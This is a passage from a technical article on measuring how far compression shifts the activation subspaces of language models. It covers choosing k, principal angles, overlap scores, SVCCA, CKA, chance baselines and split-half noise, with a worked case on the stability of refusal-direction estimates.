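| Effective rank, unsquared values | 3.0 | 3,388 |
| Effective rank, squared values | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| Participation ratio | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Stable rank | 1.3 | 1.1 |

Taking square roots reduces the advantage of the dominant direction and lets thousands of weak ones outweigh it. *Spectral Scaling Laws in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar but milder contrast between two eigenvalue-based measures. The participation ratio mainly counts dominant directions, while the entropy-based measure responds to the tail.

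None of these numbers is a natural cutoff for comparing subspaces. In Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found an effective rank of around 90 percent of the dimensions in the residual stream and the MLP outputs, and around 60 percent in the attention outputs. Ninety percent of 4,096 is about 3,690 directions, and any two subspaces of that size have an overlap of at least 0.89 because they must share most of their dimensions. The effective rank also can't exceed the number of rows. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* computes it for each batch and averages over batches, so a batch of n tokens contributes at most n to the average.

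Another approach treats A as a low-rank signal plus random noise and keeps only the singular values above a cutoff that depends on the noise level. For a square n-by-n matrix with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each entry, *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (2013) derives a cutoff of (4/√3)√n σ, or about 2.31√n σ. In the limit of large matrices, this cutoff recovers the signal with the least mean squared error. The singular values of pure noise extend up to about 2√n σ, but cutting just above that edge is a poor choice because directions barely stronger than the noise add more error than they remove. The paper also gives a formula for non-square matrices, which puts the cutoff at about 127σ for a matrix of 2,116 prompts and 4,096 coordinates.

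Activations don't fit this model well. A network run twice on the same input gives nearly the same output, so its weak directions aren't measurement noise. An analyst could take σ from the error matrix instead, which would make k the number of directions that stand out from the compression error. But that error is unlikely to be independent across coordinates, and each compressed network would get a different k.

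### Setting k by a functional test

A more direct way to choose k is to test how many directions the network needs. The analyst runs the full-precision model, replaces the layer's activations with their projection onto the first k directions, and runs the remaining layers on the result. If the data were centered, the analyst must add the mean back after the projection. The analyst then chooses the smallest k that keeps accuracy or loss within a set tolerance of the original.

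Garg and colleagues chose how many directions to keep in image classifiers with a binary search over the energy threshold, allowing a 0.1 percent drop in validation accuracy for each projection. In one layer of VGG11, a small image network, about 200 of 1,024 directions were enough for full accuracy, although they held only 80 percent of the energy. Raghu and colleagues found that keeping 25 directions in a layer with 512 neurons nearly preserved accuracy. They selected those directions by comparing two networks with SVCCA, so plain SVD might need a different number.

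Language models appear to need far more. Wang and colleagues measured how many directions it took to recover over 99 percent of the loss that results from setting a layer's activations to zero:

| Where they recorded | Share of directions needed | Out of 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 39.1% | about 1,600 |
| MLP output | 95.3% | about 3,900 |
| Residual stream | 96.9% | about 3,970 |

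The image networks only had to separate ten classes, while a language model has to predict the next token of any text, which probably explains much of the difference. By this standard, k = 50 covers a small part of what the residual stream carries, so Zhou and colleagues' description of the remaining directions as "long-tail noise" is doubtful for general text. Their prompts are much narrower, so the same test on them could well give a smaller k.

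A functional test fits the question better than an energy threshold, but the k it gives can be too large to be useful. At 3,970 of 4,096 directions, the overlap score is close to 1 for any two models. The test is more practical for attention outputs, or for narrow tasks that need only a few hundred directions. Otherwise, the analyst can use a smaller k and report the loss at that k, so that readers know how much of the layer's function the comparison covers.

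### When the two models have different spectra

Compression can change the singular values as well as the directions, so the same energy threshold may give a different k for each model. Raghu and colleagues kept enough directions of each representation to reach a 99 percent threshold. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares models before and after further training, and cuts both sets of directions to the smaller of the two sizes. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced a fine-tuning method, measures the overlap between the first i directions of one matrix and the first j of another, then divides it by the smaller of i and j.

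All three approaches can hide a loss. Suppose the full-precision singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1 along coordinates 1 to 4, and compression reduces the value along coordinate 2 from 5 to 1.5. The compressed model's values are then 10 (coordinate 1), 2 (coordinate 3), 1.5 (coordinate 2) and 1 (coordinate 4). A threshold of 90 percent of the sum of squared singular values gives k = 2 for the full-precision model but k = 1 for the compressed one, whose first direction now accounts for 93.2 percent. The overlap is 1 if we cut both to one direction, or if we compare two directions with one and divide by the smaller number. With k = 2 for both models, the overlap is 0.5 because the subspaces share only coordinate 1.

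Keeping extra directions in only one model also inflates the score. *The Grassmann distance complexity* (2024) proves that removing directions from one subspace never increases the cosines of the principal angles, so adding directions never decreases them. If the analyst divides the overlap by the smaller subspace's dimension, a subspace that spans the whole space has an overlap of 1 with any other.

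Using one k for both models avoids these problems. The full-precision model is the natural choice for setting it, because the comparison tests whether the compressed model has kept the original's directions, and because k then stays the same across 8-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit versions. Jiang and colleagues similarly took the size from a model's final layer and applied it to all the others. The write-up should also include the compressed model's energy share at that k and the k it would need to reach the same threshold. In the example, the compressed model's first two directions hold 97.0 percent of its energy, which looks unremarkable, but the number of directions needed to reach the threshold drops from two to one, which shows that the spectrum has become more concentrated.

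### The score as a curve over k

Every rule for choosing k has weaknesses, so it is better to report the overlap for all values of k, or for a series such as the powers of two. This adds little work because a single SVD of each matrix gives the directions for every k.

The curve contains information that a single score lacks. In the last example, the overlap is 1 at k = 1, 0.5 at k = 2 and 1 again at k = 3. The return to 1 shows that the compressed model still has the second direction but ranks it third. If compression had replaced that direction with one along an unused fifth coordinate, the overlap would have been 0.5 at k = 2 and 0.67 at k = 3, and it would have stayed below 1 until both subspaces included the second and fifth coordinates. A brief dip also occurs when two singular values are nearly equal and a small change swaps their order, so the analyst has to check the singular values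 to distinguish a tiny change, such as 1.01 to 0.99, from a large one, such as 5 to 1.5.

The right-hand end of the curve needs care because it has to rise. At k = d, both subspaces are the entire activation space and the overlap is 1 for any two models. *Statistical Deficiency for Task Inclusion Estimation* (2025) makes the equivalent point about a related measure, the Grassmann distance, which is zero between any two matrices of full rank. The rise begins well before that. Two k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space must have at least 2k − d dimensions in common, so once k exceeds d/2, the overlap is at least

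(2k − d)/k = 2 − d/k.

With 4,096 coordinates, the minimum score is 0.5 at k = 2,731 and 0.89 at k = 3,686. Even unrelated subspaces usually score higher than this. Their chance level is k/d, which rises in a straight line from nearly 0 to 1. Plotting this line with the curve shows how much of the rise comes from increasing k alone.

When there are fewer rows than coordinates, the curve has to stop early, because a matrix with n rows has at most n nonzero singular values, or n − 1 after centering. Any further directions the software returns are arbitrary. With Zhou and colleagues' 2,116 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the curve could extend to k = 2,116 at most, where the guaranteed minimum is only 0.06.

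A logarithmic axis for k suits these curves because it gives the first 50 of 4,096 directions nearly half the width, compared with about 1 percent on a linear axis. If the plot also marks where the first k directions capture 90, 95 and 99 percent of the full-precision model's activation energy, readers can find the score for whichever threshold they prefer.

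## Computing the overlap score and reading its value

After choosing k, the analyst compares two d-by-k matrices. V_fp holds the first k right singular directions of the full-precision layer, and V_q holds those of the compressed layer. The overlap score summarizes the angles between the two subspaces in one number, so very different changes can produce the same score.

### Principal angles and the formula

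Two lines through the origin have one angle between them, but two k-dimensional subspaces have k. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle that remains when both vectors must be perpendicular to the first pair, and so on until there are k angles. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) writes the definition with cosines:

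cos θ_i = max s^T s′,

where s and s′ are unit vectors from the two subspaces, each perpendicular to the vectors already chosen from its own subspace.

A single SVD finds all k principal angles, because their cosines are the singular values of M = V_fp^T V_q. *JIVEAdapter* (2026) gives a short proof and credits the result to a 1973 paper by Björck and Golub. Any unit vector in the full-precision subspace has the form V_fp a, and any unit vector in the compressed subspace has the form V_q b, where a and b are unit vectors of k numbers. Their dot product is a^T M b. Its largest value is the first singular value of M, and the perpendicularity conditions give the remaining singular values in order.

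The computation has four steps:

1. Check that the columns of each basis are perpendicular and have length one.
2. Multiply to get M = V_fp^T V_q. Its entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the i-th full-precision direction and the j-th compressed direction.
3. Compute the singular values σ_1, …, σ_k of M.
4. Average their squares: overlap = (σ_1² + … + σ_k²)/k.

Rounding can push a computed cosine slightly above 1, so *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026) clips the values to between 0 and 1 before converting them to angles. The matrices also need adequate numerical precision. In the same paper, rounding residue gave some matrices saved at low precision a measured rank of 16 when it should have been 4.

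An analyst who wants only the score can skip the SVD of M. The squared singular values of any matrix add up to the sum of its squared entries, which is its squared Frobenius norm. This gives two equivalent formulas:

overlap = ‖M‖_F² / k = tr(P_fp P_q) / k.

Here P_fp = V_fp V_fp^T is the projector onto the full-precision subspace, the matrix that sends each vector to the nearest point in that subspace. P_q is the same for the compressed model, and tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The two formulas agree because moving the last factor of a product to the front doesn't change its trace:

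tr(V_fp V_fp^T V_q V_q^T) = tr(V_q^T V_fp V_fp^T V_q) = ‖M‖_F².

M takes much less computation than the projectors, because it is 50 by 50 when k = 50, while each projector in a layer with 4,096 coordinates is 4,096 by 4,096. The projector formula shows that the score doesn't change when we flip the sign of a direction, reorder the directions or rotate them among themselves. Each of these changes replaces V_q with V_q Z for some orthogonal k-by-k matrix Z, so the projector becomes V_q Z Z^T V_q^T, which equals V_q V_q^T.

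### An example in three dimensions

Suppose (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) span the full-precision subspace. In the compressed model, the first direction is unchanged, but the second has tilted 60 degrees towards the third axis, to (0, 0.5, 0.866). M has 1 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The principal angles are 0 and 60 degrees, and the overlap is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

If the SVD had instead returned the sum and difference of the compressed plane's two directions, each scaled to length one, M would have the rows (0.707, 0.707) and (0.354, −0.354). The squared entries are 0.5, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.125, which again add up to 1.25, so the overlap is still 0.625. Matching directions by rank (first with first, second with second) would use only the diagonal of M and give 0.31, even though the plane is the same.

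Any two planes through the origin in three dimensions share at least a line, so one of the angles had to be 0. Two random planes score k/d = 2/3 on average, so a score of 0.625 is slightly below chance.

### Other ways to summarize the angles

Several other measures use the same angles. In the example, they give these values:

| Measure | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | mean of cos² θ_i | 0.625 |
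| Mean cosine | mean of cos θ_i | 0.75 |
| Mean angle | mean of θ_i | 30° |
| Largest angle | θ_k | 60° |
| Geodesic distance | √(Σ θ_i²), in radians | 1.05 |
| Projection distance | √(Σ sin² θ_i) | 0.87 |
| Fubini–Study distance | arccos(cos θ_1 × … × cos θ_k) | 60° |

The geodesic distance is the length of the shortest path that rotates one subspace into the other. The projection distance contains the same information as the overlap score, because overlap = 1 − (projection distance)²/k. Wang and colleagues report both and compute the projection distance as ‖P_fp − P_q‖_F/√2.

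Names for the score vary between papers, so readers need to check which formula each one uses. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) calls the mean squared cosine "overlap", while *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) calls it an alignment score. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) compares the top eight right singular directions of a model's answer representations in two languages, and uses "subspace overlap" for the mean cosine. *Low-Rank Prompt Learning* also averages the cosines, and states that its "overlap" is not the mean squared cosine.

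The difference between the overlap score and the mean cosine matters most when the scores are low. The mean cosine lies between the overlap score and its square root, so an overlap of 0.8 means a mean cosine between 0.80 and 0.89. But two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space have an overlap of about 0.012 and a mean cosine of about 0.09. Comparing that mean cosine with k/d would make the subspaces seem nearly eight times as similar as chance. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which reports mean cosines for a Llama model, avoids this error by computing its baseline from 1,000 pairs of random subspaces.

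#### Measures that collapse in high dimensions

Some of these measures stop being informative when d is large. Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, needed a measure for comparing sets of network weights with the directions in which the training loss curves most. They drew 50 random pairs of subspaces in 2,048 dimensions and rescaled each measure so that 1 meant identical and 0 meant as far apart as possible. The averages were:

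| Measure, rescaled | k/d = 0.01 | k/d = 0.05 | k/d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.400 |
| Geodesic distance | 0.052 | 0.119 | 0.365 |
| Projection distance | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.225 |
| Sine of the largest angle | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 |
| Fubini–Study distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last two measures collapse because one or a few angles can determine their value. The largest angle between two random subspaces of these sizes is almost always close to 90 degrees, so a measure based on it indicates no similarity, whatever the other angles are. The Fubini–Study distance multiplies all the cosines, and the product of a hundred numbers below 1 is usually tiny even if none of the numbers is. The geodesic distance, projection distance and overlap score combine all the angles in a way that a single large angle can't dominate.

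Among the measures that don't collapse, Fernandez and colleagues chose the overlap score because its average over random subspaces is exactly k/d. The others need a simulation to find this average for each combination of k and d. The largest angle is still worth knowing because Wedin's theorem bounds it, but on its own it can't distinguish a layer that has lost one of its 50 directions from one that has lost all 50.

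### What a score of 0.8 can mean

Zhou and colleagues report scores above 0.8 for a 4-bit model. At k = 50, a score of 0.8 could mean the compressed subspace contains 40 dimensions of the original and is perpendicular to the other 10. It could also mean all 50 dimensions have tilted by 26.6 degrees, because the squared cosine of 26.6 degrees is 0.8.

| Measure | 40 kept, 10 lost | All 50 tilted by 26.6° |
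|---|---|---|
| Overlap score | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Projection distance | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Mean cosine | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Mean angle | 18° | 26.6° |
| Largest angle | 90° | 26.6° |
| Geodesic distance | 4.97 | 3.28 |
| Fubini–Study distance | 90° | 89.8° |

Which compressed layer is closer to the original depends on the measure. The first is closer by mean angle, but the second is closer by mean cosine and geodesic distance. The Fubini–Study distance is almost at its maximum for both.

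The difference matters for a probe whose direction lies in the full-precision subspace. If every angle is 26.6 degrees, projecting the probe direction onto the compressed subspace keeps 80 percent of its squared length, whatever the direction. If 10 dimensions are missing, the projection can keep anywhere from zero to 100 percent, depending on the direction.

The mean cosine is a quick way to tell the cases apart. It lies between the overlap score and the score's square root. A value near the score means that most angles are close to 0 or 90 degrees, and a value near the square root means that the angles are similar to each other. Plotting all the angles is better still. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) does this for subspaces of output scores and adds the angles between random subspaces as dashed lines.

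The angles show how far the subspace has moved, but the rows of M are needed to see which of the original directions are affected. The sum of the squared entries in row i is the share of the i-th full-precision direction's squared length that lies in the compressed subspace. The overlap score is the average of these k shares, so plotting them against i shows whether the loss of overlap is in the leading directions or the later ones.

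### Weighting the directions by energy

The overlap score weights every direction equally, regardless of how much spectral energy it holds. Suppose a layer has 4,096 coordinates, and one of the 50 directions being compared holds 95 percent of the spectral energy. If compression preserves this direction but replaces the other 49 at random, the preserved direction contributes 1/50, or 0.02, and chance overlap among the others adds about 0.01. The score is then about 0.03, even though the compressed subspace still captures at least 95 percent of the original energy.

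An alternative is to measure how much of the full-precision model's energy the compressed subspace captures, relative to what the full-precision subspace captures:

energy-weighted score = ‖A_fp V_q‖_F² / ‖A_fp V_fp‖_F².

The result can't exceed 1, because no other set of k directions captures more of A_fp than its own first k right singular directions. *Keep It CALM* (2026), which studies text-to-image models, uses a similar measure for individual text embeddings called captured energy, the share of an embedding's squared length that lies in a given subspace.

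The last two rows of this table come from the examples used earlier for choosing k:

| Change | k | Overlap score | Energy-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the direction with 95% of the energy survives | 50 | 0.03 | at least 0.95 |
| Only the direction with 95% of the energy is lost | 50 | 0.98 | at most 0.05 |
| Singular values of 1.01 and 0.99 change places | 3 | 0.67 | 0.9997 |
| A singular value falls from 5 to 1.5 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

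The energy-weighted score barely changes in the near-tie, because the new subspace captures almost as much energy as the old one. In the last row, the compressed subspace misses energy that the full-precision layer had along its second direction, and the score falls to 0.83.

The energy-weighted score is therefore better for measuring how much of the original activations the compressed subspace can reproduce. The unweighted score is better when weak directions might matter, for example because a probe or steering vector uses one. Massive activations are another reason to prefer the unweighted score. If a single spike holds 99 percent of the energy, the energy-weighted score will be at least 0.99 whenever the compressed subspace still contains the spike's direction, so the analyst would have to remove the spike before weighting.

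The energy-weighted score is also asymmetric. If compression creates a strong new direction outside the original subspace, that direction may displace only the weakest of the original k directions, so the score would hardly change. The reverse calculation, the share of the compressed model's energy that the full-precision subspace captures, would fall sharply. Both calculations use matrices the analyst already has, so it makes sense to report them together.

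### SVCCA and CKA

SVCCA and CKA, the measures researchers most often use to compare network layers, compare patterns across the n inputs, so they are closer to comparing U than comparing V. Both subtract the mean row first.

#### SVCCA

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) looks for a weighted sum of one layer's coordinates and a weighted sum of the other's that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for the next pair, uncorrelated with the first, and continues in the same way. The correlation of two patterns with mean zero is the cosine of the angle between them, so canonical correlations are also cosines of principal angles, in the n-dimensional space of input patterns. Raghu and colleagues truncate each layer with an SVD before applying CCA and average the correlations. If both layers keep k directions,

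SVCCA = (1/k) Σ σ_i(U_fp^T U_q),

where U_fp and U_q hold the first k left singular directions and σ_i(·) is the i-th singular value. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, also list a version that averages the squares. That version is the overlap score with U in place of V.

Like the overlap score, SVCCA weights all retained directions equally. In *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018) argue that a plain average of the correlations usually underestimates similarity, because networks don't rely on all the dimensions of a layer. They gave two artificial layers some shared signal and varied the amount of unshared noise. The plain average fell as the share of noise dimensions grew, and SVCCA did somewhat better. Their own measure, projection-weighted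 CCA, weights each correlation by how much of the original layer's output the matching pattern accounts for, and it was largely stable.

#### Linear CKA

Centered kernel alignment starts from the n-by-n table A A^T, which contains the dot product of every pair of inputs' activations. Linear CKA treats the two models' tables as long vectors and takes the cosine of the angle between them. With centered matrices, this is

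CKA = ‖A_q^T A_fp‖_F² / (‖A_fp^T A_fp‖_F ‖A_q^T A_q‖_F).

Kornblith and colleagues rewrite the formula using the SVDs of both matrices. Let s_i and u_i be the singular values and left singular directions of the full-precision matrix, and t_j and w_j those of the compressed one. Then

CKA = Σ_i Σ_j s_i² t_j² (u_i · w_j)² / (√(Σ_i s_i⁴) √(Σ_j t_j⁴)).

CKA compares every pattern in one model with every pattern in the other and weights each comparison by the product of the two energies, which strongly favours the leading directions. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that the effect of changing a principal component on CKA grows with the square of that component's variance. In the example with 95 percent of the energy in one direction, suppose the pattern along that direction is preserved while the other 49, which share the remaining energy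 equally, become unrelated to the originals. CKA is then above 0.999, although the overlap score is about 0.03.

The effect also appears in less extreme spectra. If the singular values are 10, 5, 2 and 1, and compression reduces the 5 to 1.5 while leaving every pattern unchanged, that direction loses 91 percent of its energy but CKA falls only to 0.98.

#### Which changes each measure can detect

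The three-row example from the beginning, with the rows (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), shows how the measures differ. These values are for centered data and k = 1:

| Change in the compressed layer | Overlap score | SVCCA | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations for inputs 1 and 2 change places | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Activations for inputs 2 and 3 change places | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The layer's coordinates rotate by the earlier matrix R | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
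| Every activation doubles | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Every row shifts by the same amount | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Exchanging inputs 2 and 3 keeps the principal direction the same but changes the inputs' positions along it, so only SVCCA and CKA change. Exchanging inputs 1 and 2 affects none of the three measures because, after centering, it only reverses the sign of every activation, and none of the measures depends on sign. An entry-by-entry comparison of the centered matrices would reveal the reversal, because their cosine similarity would be −1.

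The rotation, by contrast, lowers the overlap but leaves SVCCA and CKA at 1. This makes them convenient for evaluating methods like QuaRot, but they can't show whether a probe built on the original model will still work on the compressed one.

Random error is a more realistic case. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with variances 4 and 1, and compression adds independent noise with variance 1 to both. With enough inputs, the variances become 5 and 2, and the leading direction is still the first coordinate. The overlap for k = 1 is therefore 1, although each input's position along that direction is now partly noise. SVCCA falls to √(4/5), or about 0.89, and CKA to about 0.77. The overlap score can miss even large errors when they are spread evenly over the coordinates.

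CKA can also exaggerate the effect of noise. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) takes two otherwise identical representations and adds strong, irrelevant noise to one across many dimensions. CKA then drops to order √(k/n) or lower, where k is the number of dimensions in the noise-free representation and n is the number of inputs.

SVCCA is more sensitive than CKA to a shortage of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues prove that any measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes to a layer, such as CCA, gives the same uninformative result for every layer with at least as many independent dimensions as there are inputs. Untruncated CCA could have this problem with Zhou and colleagues' data, which has 2,116 prompts for a layer with 4,096 coordinates. Truncating to 50 directions, as SVCCA would, avoids the problem.

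The best-known evidence in favour of CKA comes from a layer-matching test by Kornblith and colleagues. They trained ten image networks with the same ten-layer design from different random starting points, then used each measure to match each layer to its counterpart in another network. The match was correct 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, but only 9.9 and 15.1 percent of the time with the two versions of SVCCA. On a set of transformers, however, all the measures did reasonably well. The test also differs from comparing a model with its compressed version, because a compressed model usually inherits the original's coordinates, while independently trained networks have unrelated ones.

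A low CKA doesn't prove that two models behave differently. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows that two networks can compute the same function and have a CKA close to zero. *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?* (2026) warns against using CKA to measure whether two models can do the same tasks.

When CKA and the overlap score disagree, splitting the activations can help show why. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, studied image classifiers after attempts to remove one class of training data. They split each activation vector into a part along a chosen direction and a part perpendicular to it, then computed CKA for each part. For a compressed language model, the natural choice is the direction with the most energy. If CKA is high for the whole layer but low for the perpendicular part, the high value comes mainly from that direction.

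## Telling a real change from chance and sampling noise

Judging whether an overlap score shows a real change requires comparing it with the scores expected from chance and from sampling noise. Sampling noise affects the score because the SVD estimates a layer's principal directions from a limited set of examples.

### The chance level

Fernandez and colleagues prove that the chance level is exactly k/d, starting from the projector formula, overlap = tr(P_1 P_2)/k:

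1. A column q of a random basis is equally likely to point in any direction, so the average of q q^T is I/d, where I is the identity matrix.
2. P_2 is the sum of k such terms, so its average is (k/d) I.
3. The two subspaces are independent, so the expected trace of P_1 P_2 is (k/d) tr(P_1). The trace of P_1 is k, which makes this k²/d, and dividing by k gives k/d.

In a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the chance level is 0.012 at k = 50 and 0.122 at k = 500. The overlap between random subspaces varies little around these levels, with a standard deviation of about √2(1 − k/d)/d, or 0.0003 in both cases. Even a score of 0.02 at k = 50 would therefore be clear evidence against chance.

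A chance-corrected score puts chance at 0 and identical subspaces at 1:

corrected overlap = (overlap − k/d) / (1 − k/d).

| k (of 4,096) | Chance level | Overlap | Corrected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.012 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.122 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| 3,686 | 0.900 | 0.92 | 0.20 |

The correction matters little for a small subspace but a great deal for a large one. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) use a stricter version for measures such as CKA. They set zero at a high percentile of the chance distribution instead of its average, so a score has to be significantly above chance to count. They simulate chance by shuffling the rows of one activation matrix, which breaks the link between the two models' inputs. Shuffling doesn't work for the overlap score, which doesn't depend on row order, so the analyst has to use random subspaces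 instead.

The chance level of k/d applies when the subspaces could lie anywhere in the activation space. If a layer's activations mostly occupy 400 of its 4,096 dimensions, two random 50-dimensional subspaces within those 400 have an expected overlap of 50/400, or 0.125, which is about ten times the k/d value of 0.012.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* looks for the subspaces that Llama-3.1-8B uses to add numbers, months, weekdays and hours. Around layer 18, the subspaces for different tasks are much more similar than the paper's random 16-dimensional ones. However, the search for each subspace starts inside the span of the leading principal components that together hold at least 90 percent of the variance. Two subspaces that start in the same smaller region could overlap more than random ones even if the tasks had nothing in common. Drawing the random subspaces from that region would give a fairer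 baseline.

### Why the same model gives different directions

Running the SVD separately on two halves of the examples gives different principal subspaces, even though the model is the same. The overlap between these subspaces is the split-half null, and it depends heavily on how strong the directions are.

A simplified layer shows the size of the effect. Let the activations have variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is L, and let g be the number of coordinates divided by the number of examples. When both numbers are large, a standard result in random matrix theory gives the squared cosine between the estimated and the true direction as

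c = (1 − g/(L − 1)²) / (1 + g/(L − 1)),

provided that L − 1 is greater than √g. Below that point, c is 0 and the estimate contains no information about the true direction. The two halves have independent errors, so the expected overlap between their estimates is c². Half of the 2,116 prompts that Zhou and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B is 1,058, which gives g = 3.87 for 4,096 coordinates:

| Variance along the strong direction | Split-half overlap (k = 1) |
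|---|---|
| 100 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 0 |

A direction with ten times the variance of any other still has a split-half overlap below one half. Real layers have many directions of unequal strength, so these figures don't predict the result for Llama, but estimates of weaker directions are generally less stable. Small gaps between singular values also make directions less stable, both across samples and under compression.

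*On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) derives the expected overlaps for a whole spectrum. For a typical direction outside the few strongest, the squared cosine between estimates from two independent samples from the same distribution is only of order 1/d. The formulas need only the observed eigenvalues. The paper also proposes a test of whether two samples share one true covariance matrix. The test relies on a particular model of random noise, so for activations it is safer to split the data and measure the overlap directly.

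The two halves must not share information. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so the analyst should assign each whole document to one half. Identical rows, which Zhou and colleagues' templates can produce, also belong in the same half. Otherwise the halves agree too closely, which makes the split-half null too high and can make ordinary noise look like an effect of compression. *Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods* (2025) analyses the general case of two samples that share some data.

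### Bootstrapping

When there are too few examples to split, analysts commonly use the bootstrap instead. They draw n rows at random from the original n, allowing repeats, recompute the SVD, and do this many times. The spread of the results indicates how much the directions depend on the sample.

Bootstrap overlaps can't stand in for split-half overlaps, because each resample contains about 63 percent of the original rows and so agrees with the original more than a fresh sample of the same size would. All resamples also lie in the subspace spanned by the original rows, which *Fast, Exact Bootstrap Principal Component Analysis for p>1 million* (2014) uses to save computation. This is a limitation when n is smaller than d. With 2,116 rows and 4,096 coordinates, the resampled directions can't leave those 2,116 dimensions, while directions from new prompts could.

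It is better to compute each resample's overlap with the original direction and then average the overlaps than to average the resampled directions first. Averaging the directions removes most of the noise that the procedure is meant to measure. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), a study of the weather model Aurora, averages the directions from 1,000 resamples and reports the cosine between that average and the original direction. If every resampled direction had a cosine of 0.7 with the original and the errors were unrelated, the average would still have a cosine above 0.999.

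*A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* uses both a bootstrap and random subspaces. For each of five categories of request that a model might refuse, it computes a two-dimensional subspace from differences between activations on matched prompts. It then resamples the prompts and repeats the whole calculation, including the centering and the removal of directions that the categories share. For the random baseline, it fills a matrix with Gaussian noise and makes its columns orthonormal. The random subspaces have an overlap of about 0.0005, in line with 2/d. The other results were:

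| Model | Same category, resampled prompts | Different categories |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.686 | 0.667 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.402 | 0.266 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.331 | 0.332 |

The paper calls the subspaces "highly reproducible" because the resampled overlaps are 707 to 1,464 times the chance level. But in Llama and Mistral, a category's subspace overlaps with its own resampled version hardly more than with a different category's subspace. The comparison is rough because the first column comes from one layer and the second averages over twelve. Still, it shows that an overlap far above chance doesn't necessarily mean a subspace is reproducible. An overlap of 0.33 between a full-precision and a compressed Mistral would be hundreds of times the chance level, but subspaces this unstable could produce it even if compression had no effect.

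### A worked case: the refusal direction

In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) applies the split-half idea to quantization. He studies the refusal direction, which is the mean activation on harmful prompts minus the mean on harmless ones. Researchers use this direction to detect or change whether a model refuses a request. Varshney asks how similar two estimates of this direction would be if only the prompts differed.

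#### The formula

Suppose each class has n prompts, and each coordinate has standard deviation σ within each class. The true class means are a distance δ apart, and the separation is ρ = δ/σ.

1. Each half of the data has n/2 prompts per class, so each class mean has an error variance of 2σ²/n per coordinate. The difference between the two means has an error variance of 4σ²/n.
2. The errors in the two halves are independent, so the expected dot product of the two estimated directions is δ².
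3. The errors make each estimate longer. Its expected squared length is δ² + 4dσ²/n.

Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives the approximate cosine between the halves:

expected cosine ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d.

The quantity κ measures the signal's strength relative to the sampling noise. It rises with the number of prompts and the squared separation, and falls with the number of coordinates. A κ of 4 gives a cosine of 0.5, a κ of 36 gives 0.9, and a κ of 396 gives 0.99. Varshney checked the formula against simulations in eleven settings, with κ from 0.77 to 627, and the largest error was 0.0015.

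The formula is an old one from statistics. The missing ingredient was ρ, which Varshney measured in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model with 1,536 coordinates per layer, using 256 prompts per class:

| Layer | Separation ρ | κ | Cosine from the formula | Measured split-half cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34.3 | 196 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 8 | 33.5 | 188 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 180 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
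| 16 | 61.3 | 627 | 0.994 | 0.994 |
| 20 | 59.0 | 581 | 0.993 | 0.994 |
| 24 | 56.1 | 525 | 0.992 | 0.993 |

The separation depends on the prompts as well as the model. In a first run, some harmless prompts asked for a summary of a passage but left the passage out. Correcting these prompts lowered ρ from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 and raised it from 52.5 to 56.1 at layer 24.

#### Why a cosine of 0.996 is ambiguous

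In 2025, Chhabra and Khalili reported a cosine of 0.996 between the refusal directions of full-precision and quantized models, but did not say how many prompts they used. Varshney estimated the split-half cosine for Chhabra and Khalili's model, Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates. Because ρ is unknown for that model, Varshney used two alternative assumptions: that ρ equals the highest value in Qwen, or that the separation per dimension, ρ/√d, is the same as in Qwen.

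| Prompts per class | Same ρ | Same separation per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.958 | 0.984 |
| 256 | 0.983 | 0.994 |
| 512 | 0.992 | 0.997 |
| 1,024 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

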